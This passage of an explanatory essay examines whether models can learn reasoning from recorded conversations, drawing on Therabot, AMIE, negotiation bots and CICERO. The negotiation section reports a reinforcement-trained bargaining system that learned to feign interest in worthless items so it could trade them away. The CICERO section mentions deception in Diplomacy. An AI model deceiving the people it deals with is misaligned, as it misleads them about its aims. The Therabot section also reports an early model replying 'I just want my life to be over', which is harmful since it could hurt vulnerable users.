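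From the raw version, a model might learn only that "Almost!" follows a wrong answer. The inferred thought explains how a child could arrive at 11, and a model might learn more about teaching subtraction from it than from the tutor's account, but it isn't why this tutor chose to count. Her account might also be wrong, since people often misreport their reasons, but it draws on information missing from the transcript, such as how the student had been answering all morning.

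Whether the mistake matters depends on what the model is for. A developer building a tutor can use any thought that leads to good teaching. But the false thought can lead to wrong predictions about what this tutor will do. Suppose the next problem is 17 − 4, which needs no borrowing. A model given the inferred thought would predict that she will let the student try it alone. But if she believes he is guessing, she will probably have him count again.

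### Finding out whether an inferred thought is true

Methods that reward or select thoughts by how well they predict a text can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both make "Let's count down six from 15" likely and would score highly. A tester needs evidence from outside the exchange, most directly from the person who had the thought.

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such evidence for typed conversations between people and chatbots. While using a chatbot for everyday tasks, 1,058 people privately wrote 10,174 notes on why they had sent a message or how they felt about a reply. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to infer the notes from the conversations, and a language model rated how closely each guess matched the real note. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap, the average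 was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions.

This is the best evidence here that plausible thoughts are often wrong, or at least incomplete. All three models are far stronger than the GPT-4o-mini that wrote thoughts for Ruan and colleagues. But a low score doesn't always mean a guess was false, because a person may have had several reasons and noted only one. A language model judged the guesses, and asking people to record their thoughts may have changed how they used the chatbot.

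The real notes helped the three models predict a person's next message. The models' average score for similarity of meaning was 21.6 out of 100 with the conversation alone and 30.6 with the person's notes as well. Jin and colleagues did not test replacing the notes with thoughts the models had inferred, which would show how much of the benefit depends on the notes being true. If inferred thoughts also raised the score to about 30, errors in them would matter little for predicting the next message.

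Jin and colleagues also used the notes for training. They found replies that had disappointed people, used a model to rewrite those replies, and trained a 4B model to prefer the new versions. On an instruction-following test, its win rate rose from 22.5% to 43.6% when the rewrites relied on people's next messages, and to 48.1% when they relied on private reactions. They found about 1,000 disappointing replies from the reactions but only 450 from the messages, so part of the difference may come from having more examples. The test also doesn't measure whether the model learned how people reason.

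Two of the experiments used mismatched thoughts as controls: unrelated chunks in Ruan and colleagues' experiment and random decisions in the tutoring one. Such controls can show whether a thought has to fit its context, but not whether the speaker had that thought.

The most informative evaluation would change a fact in the conversation so that the two explanations lead to different replies. A tester could tell the tutor that the student had also typed, "6 take away 5 is 1, and then there's the ten". If she had thought he was guessing, she should now change her approach, but she has no reason to if she had already seen a problem with borrowing. The tester could then check which thought had led a model to predict her new reply. Neither the pretraining studies nor the tutoring study ran this test, and ThoughtTrace compared inferred thoughts with people's notes without changing any facts in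 the conversation.

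## What developers found when they built systems from recorded conversation

Developers who need a working product rarely run controls like these. They train a system on the conversations they can get, look at its output, and often change several things at once if they don't like it. Each of their accounts describes a single case. It can reveal an unexpected problem, but it usually can't show which change fixed it.

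### A therapy chatbot that copied the wrong people

Therabot is a chatbot for people with problems such as depression and anxiety. Nick Jacobson, one of its developers at Dartmouth's medical school, describes its history in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?* His team began in 2019 by training a model on hundreds of thousands of typed conversations from online peer-support forums for mental health. Earlier research had found that such forums can help people. But when the team told the model that they felt depressed and asked what to do, it answered like someone who was also depressed. One of its replies was "I just want my life to be over," according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025).

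Next-token prediction rewards a model for answering one description of despair with another if forum members often do so. Members may take comfort from hearing that someone else has been through the same thing, but a model that copies their words hasn't been through it.

The team then trained a new model on dialogues from thousands of videos made to train therapists, some with real patients and some with actors. This model answered the same opening question with "mm hmm". Within about five turns, it often traced the user's problems to their mother or their parents in general. The team was happy with only about one in ten of its replies.

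A calculation suggests why a model might answer like this. Suppose a therapist says "mm hmm" in 20% of her turns, and the other 80% are spread evenly over 400 different sentences. Each of those has a probability of 0.2%, so "mm hmm" is 100 times as likely as any other single reply, even though she usually says something more substantial. In person, she may also be nodding, and the patient takes this as an invitation to go on, but in a chat window "mm hmm" just looks like a bad answer.

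Jacobson concluded that the models had copied the patterns in the data well, but that the data were wrong for a chatbot. His team then wrote its own dialogues. They worked through treatment manuals tested in clinical trials, invented patients, and wrote both sides of each conversation, choosing techniques that would work in text. Like the experienced teachers who rewrote tutors' replies, they wrote what an expert should say, and a second team member reviewed every dialogue. About 100 people spent more than 100,000 hours on the whole project. Six months before ChatGPT launched, a small model trained on these dialogues gave replies that the team judged right about 90% of the time. The Daily Beast's *Chatbots are taking over the world of therapy* adds that the rest were "weird" and lacked "human-ness".

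The rise from 10% to 90% is large, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned too little reasoning from the therapy recordings or just too many fillers such as "mm hmm". The new dialogues left out the fillers, but the team had also written them for text chat, based them on tested treatments and checked them. The team rated the replies itself, presumably by much the same standards it had used to write the dialogues.

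The later clinical trial doesn't settle this either. It was the first trial of a generative AI psychotherapy chatbot, according to The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025). The team planned to enroll 210 people with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Half could use Therabot immediately, and the rest went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that the chatbot helped, though the researchers caution that much work remains before such systems can treat people.

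The trial compared the final system with a waiting list, and no participants used the version trained on therapy transcripts. The underlying models had also changed by then. Jacobson told Crisis Now that the trial used Falcon and Llama 2, which did not exist when the project began. The team had also spent about two years looking for dangerous replies, such as helping someone with an eating disorder to lose weight, and writing new training examples to correct them. Any of these changes may have contributed to the benefit.

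### Nearly 99,000 medical visits

Google trained its medical chatbot AMIE on a much larger set of recordings. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes 98,919 transcripts of in-person visits to more than 1,000 American clinicians over ten years. Google fine-tuned PaLM 2, a general language model, on 89,027 of these transcripts, along with medical exam questions, summaries of patients' notes and other material.

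From each visit, the researchers chose an average of three turns by the doctor and three by the patient, and trained the model to predict only those turns from the conversation so far. Visits averaged about 150 turns, so the chosen ones made up about 4% of the total. Each had at least 30 characters, which would exclude "mm hmm". When the model had to predict what the patient said, the researchers also gave it facts the patient would have known before the conversation began, such as the reason for the visit.

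Tu and colleagues name two limits of such recordings. They cover too few medical conditions and situations, and they are noisy, with interruptions, slang, sarcasm and references to things that nobody names. The researchers therefore added simulated consultations:

1. AMIE searches the web for information about a condition and writes a description of a patient who has it, including the right diagnosis.
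2. Copies of AMIE play the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decides when the conversation is over.
3. Another copy, which knows the diagnosis, criticises the doctor's performance. The doctor then starts the consultation again, and this happens twice.
4. The researchers discard consultations in which the doctor missed the diagnosis, and train AMIE on the rest together with the original data.

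Each round of simulation produced 11,686 dialogues about 5,230 conditions, while the recordings covered 168 conditions and reasons for visiting. The simulated consultations averaged only 21 turns because they imitated text chat. Each had a known diagnosis, so software could check the simulated doctor's conclusion. But AMIE generated them after its first round of training on data that included the real transcripts, so the recordings may have influenced them.

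The researchers compared the finished system, AMIE, with 20 primary care doctors on 159 invented cases. Actors played the patients and chatted by text with either AMIE or a doctor, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors weren't used to consulting by text chat, and AMIE's longer replies may have made it seem more caring.

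In a comparison that comes closer to testing reasoning, AMIE diagnosed patients about as accurately from the doctors' consultations as from its own, and still more accurately than the doctors did. Its advantage therefore seems to come from interpreting what patients said, not from asking better questions. But this doesn't show that the recordings taught it to interpret symptoms. It had also trained on 11,450 exam questions, and before each reply it wrote an analysis of the symptoms, the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. To find out what the recordings contributed, the researchers would have to train another copy without them.

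### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Negotiation can be scored, so a developer can tell whether a system bargains well or only sounds as if it does. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 typed negotiations between people paid through a crowdsourcing site. Each pair had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, which together were worth 10 points to that person, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree.

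The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the messages, given one person's private values. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily. It averaged 4.7 points when negotiating with people, who averaged 5.8. Lewis and colleagues explain that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so acceptance tends to get a higher probability than any particular counter-offer. The therapist's "mm hmm" tends to get a higher probability than any particular longer reply for the same reason.

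The way the researchers chose words may have made this worse. They sharpened the model's probabilities, which has the effect of squaring each one and then rescaling them to add up to one. Suppose people would accept an offer 40% of the time and otherwise make one of ten counter-offers, with a probability of 6% each. If we treat each reply as a single choice, the sharpened probability of accepting is

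0.4² / (0.4² + 10 × 0.06²) = 0.16 / 0.196

or about 82%. People averaged 6.0 points when they bargained with each other, and a perfect copy of them should do about as well. The network's low score therefore partly reflects poor imitation of people who bargained better.

Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of making the network pursue points. In the first, it practised against a fixed copy of itself, and reinforcement learning rewarded high scores. In the second, it wrote ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the highest expected score.

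| Version | Average points, model against person | Talks that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With practice | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version with both methods beat its human partners, but it earned no more than the version trained only to imitate people, because so many negotiations ended without a deal. It tended to repeat its demands, and people often chose to get nothing rather than agree. The imitation model it had practised against gave in more easily. The system also learned to feign interest in items it didn't value. In one negotiation, it asked for books that were worth nothing to it, then gave them up in exchange for the hats it wanted.

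Planning alone raised the score, with no further training of the imitation model. The model had evidently learned something about how offers lead to deals that it didn't use when it only chose likely replies. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn more from conversations than its replies show. But planning could use what the model had learned only because the researchers supplied a score to aim for, and Joan and Tariq's argument has no such score.

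### Diplomacy with a separate planner

Five years later, researchers at Meta combined dialogue with planning on a much larger scale. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They make private deals that nobody has to keep, then all reveal their moves at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO, which learned to write messages from about 12.9 million messages typed in 40,408 online games.

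A planner separate from CICERO's language model decided what to do. It predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, then chose moves for CICERO and proposed moves for the player CICERO was talking to. The language model turned this plan into a message, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have been bad strategy. The planner learned by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play.

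To train the language model to connect plans with messages, the researchers needed the plan behind each message in the old games. A player's eventual moves were a poor guide, because players lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained another model on exchanges that seemed truthful and used it to infer which moves each message implied. On a small test set, the inferred moves matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

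Experts then judged messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations.

| What the model could use | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| The conversation and the board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| The conversation, the board and the plan | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Perplexity is another way of expressing average log-probability, and lower perplexity is better. A fall from 8.02 to 7.70 means the average log-probability per token rose only from about −2.08 to −2.04, yet the share of messages that contradicted the board fell from 38% to 13%. The average score reflects little of this improvement, as in the example of the doctor who reads a test result aloud.

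Most of the improvement in fitting the board came from showing the board to the model. The players could see it as they typed, so they had no reason to describe it in full. A developer with recordings from the food bank might similarly note in each transcript how many bags were on the shelf.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game, with more than double the human players' average score. It is less clear how much its conversation contributed. The computer scientist Jonathan Gratch points out in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* that experts found about 10% of its messages inconsistent with its plan or the game. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games between CICERO and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They concluded that it won through strategy and was still weak at persuasion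 and deception. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which offers a way to test any language model at the game, cites their result as a sign that special training in communication may matter less than people had thought.

Because CICERO's planner handled most of the strategy, the system's high ranking isn't evidence that its language model learned strategy from 12.9 million messages.

### Why a speech system avoided real phone calls

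Recorded speech should be most useful for systems that talk aloud. Some of these can listen and speak at the same time, so a user can interrupt them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues built such a system in *The Silent Thought* (2026) but decided against relying on existing recordings. They argue that there are too few and that most are casual chats between equals, like the telephone calls between strangers in the Fisher collection. An assistant has to follow instructions, and people rarely do that in such calls.

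The developers instead created about 620,000 hours of mostly synthetic speech, more than 300 times the size of the Fisher collection. For 530,000 of those hours, software split ordinary written passages between two synthetic voices, which took turns reading, usually one sentence at a time. Another 70,000 hours contain questions and answers written by language models. The last 20,000 hours use clips of real speech, and a model added a question about each clip. The developers included these clips mainly to expose the system to natural voices and background noise.

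The largest part of this material alternates between speakers like a conversation, but the speakers don't respond to each other, so it resembles DocTalk's rearranged Wikipedia articles more than a discussion. After training on this part alone, the system still answered 61.3% of the questions correctly on a spoken version of OpenBookQA, the science test, compared with 74.2% for the finished system. Wu and colleagues were surprised that it could follow instructions at all at the earlier stage, because they had expected talk between equals to be poor training for an assistant. They suggest that the ability came from the text model they started with, which was already instruction-tuned.

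That result weakens their objection to Fisher a little, because material in the wrong format did not stop the system from answering questions. *Chronological Thinking in Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, makes the same objection and uses about 15,200 hours of synthetic dialogue. In both papers, the researchers explain why they chose synthetic speech, but they do not report training a version on real conversation to see whether it would have done worse.

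### What laboratories were collecting in 2026

Reports about the largest AI companies describe other kinds of human data. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several possible replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

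In a different effort, OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations, according to a Wired report cited by the Greek news site Liberal.gr. The companies asked them to remove confidential information first.

Neither project records people talking to each other. In a ChatGPT conversation, a person types to a machine, which has no experience or stake of its own to argue from. The contractors' criticisms may contain reasons, but only for preferring one reply to another. A spreadsheet records the results of someone's work and perhaps the calculations, but not the meeting where colleagues argued over which figures to trust. If Joan uploaded the food bank's stock list, a model could learn how many bags went out on Thursday, but not that Tariq had wanted to give away one more.

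These reports don't show that the companies tried recorded conversation and rejected it. The companies may have been collecting it too, or may have found work files and chats more useful for their products. Such commercial choices are weak evidence about what a model can learn.

### Were the recordings just badly chosen?

In therapy, medicine and negotiation, developers found that a likely reply was often not a good one. They compensated by adding something from outside the recordings, such as a treatment manual, a known diagnosis, a score or a planner. Their recordings may have been the wrong ones, so these results don't establish that recorded conversation in general is poor material for teaching a model to reason.

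Therabot is the best evidence for this explanation. The dialogues that finally worked were conversations too, so the conversational form can't have been the obstacle. The forum posts came from people in the wrong role and the training videos from the wrong medium. Some of the damage also looks easy to avoid. A rule like AMIE's, which ignored very short turns, would have removed "mm hmm" from the replies the model learned to give, but it would not have stopped the model from blaming people's parents, since that takes a full sentence. Videos made for teaching may show such interpretations more often than ordinary therapy does. If so, better recordings would help with this too.

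The bargaining experiment is harder to explain in this way. The conversations were typed, like the system's own, and came from the exact task it had to perform. The researchers also gave the network the private values behind each person's messages, but it still gave in too easily. However, the network was tiny by current standards and had no pretraining, and the sharpened probabilities may have exaggerated the fault. A modern model might copy those bargainers much better.

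CICERO's developers also had conversations suited to their task, and many more of them. They added a planner because a model trained only to imitate players would not learn to outperform them. Recordings of better speakers can raise that limit but can't remove it. Imitation is enough for predicting what a person will do, but a developer who wants better decisions than that person's needs some way to tell which decisions are better.

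Poorly chosen recordings therefore explain much of what went wrong with the therapy systems, and may explain the doubts about Fisher. To test this directly, therapists could treat consenting patients by text chat. Researchers could train one copy of a model on those sessions and another on the same amount of dialogue written from manuals, then ask clinicians to rate the replies without knowing which copy wrote them. A third copy could train on the real sessions plus the therapists' notes on why they replied as they did. If the third copy did much better than the first, the missing reasons would have mattered more than the choice of recordings.
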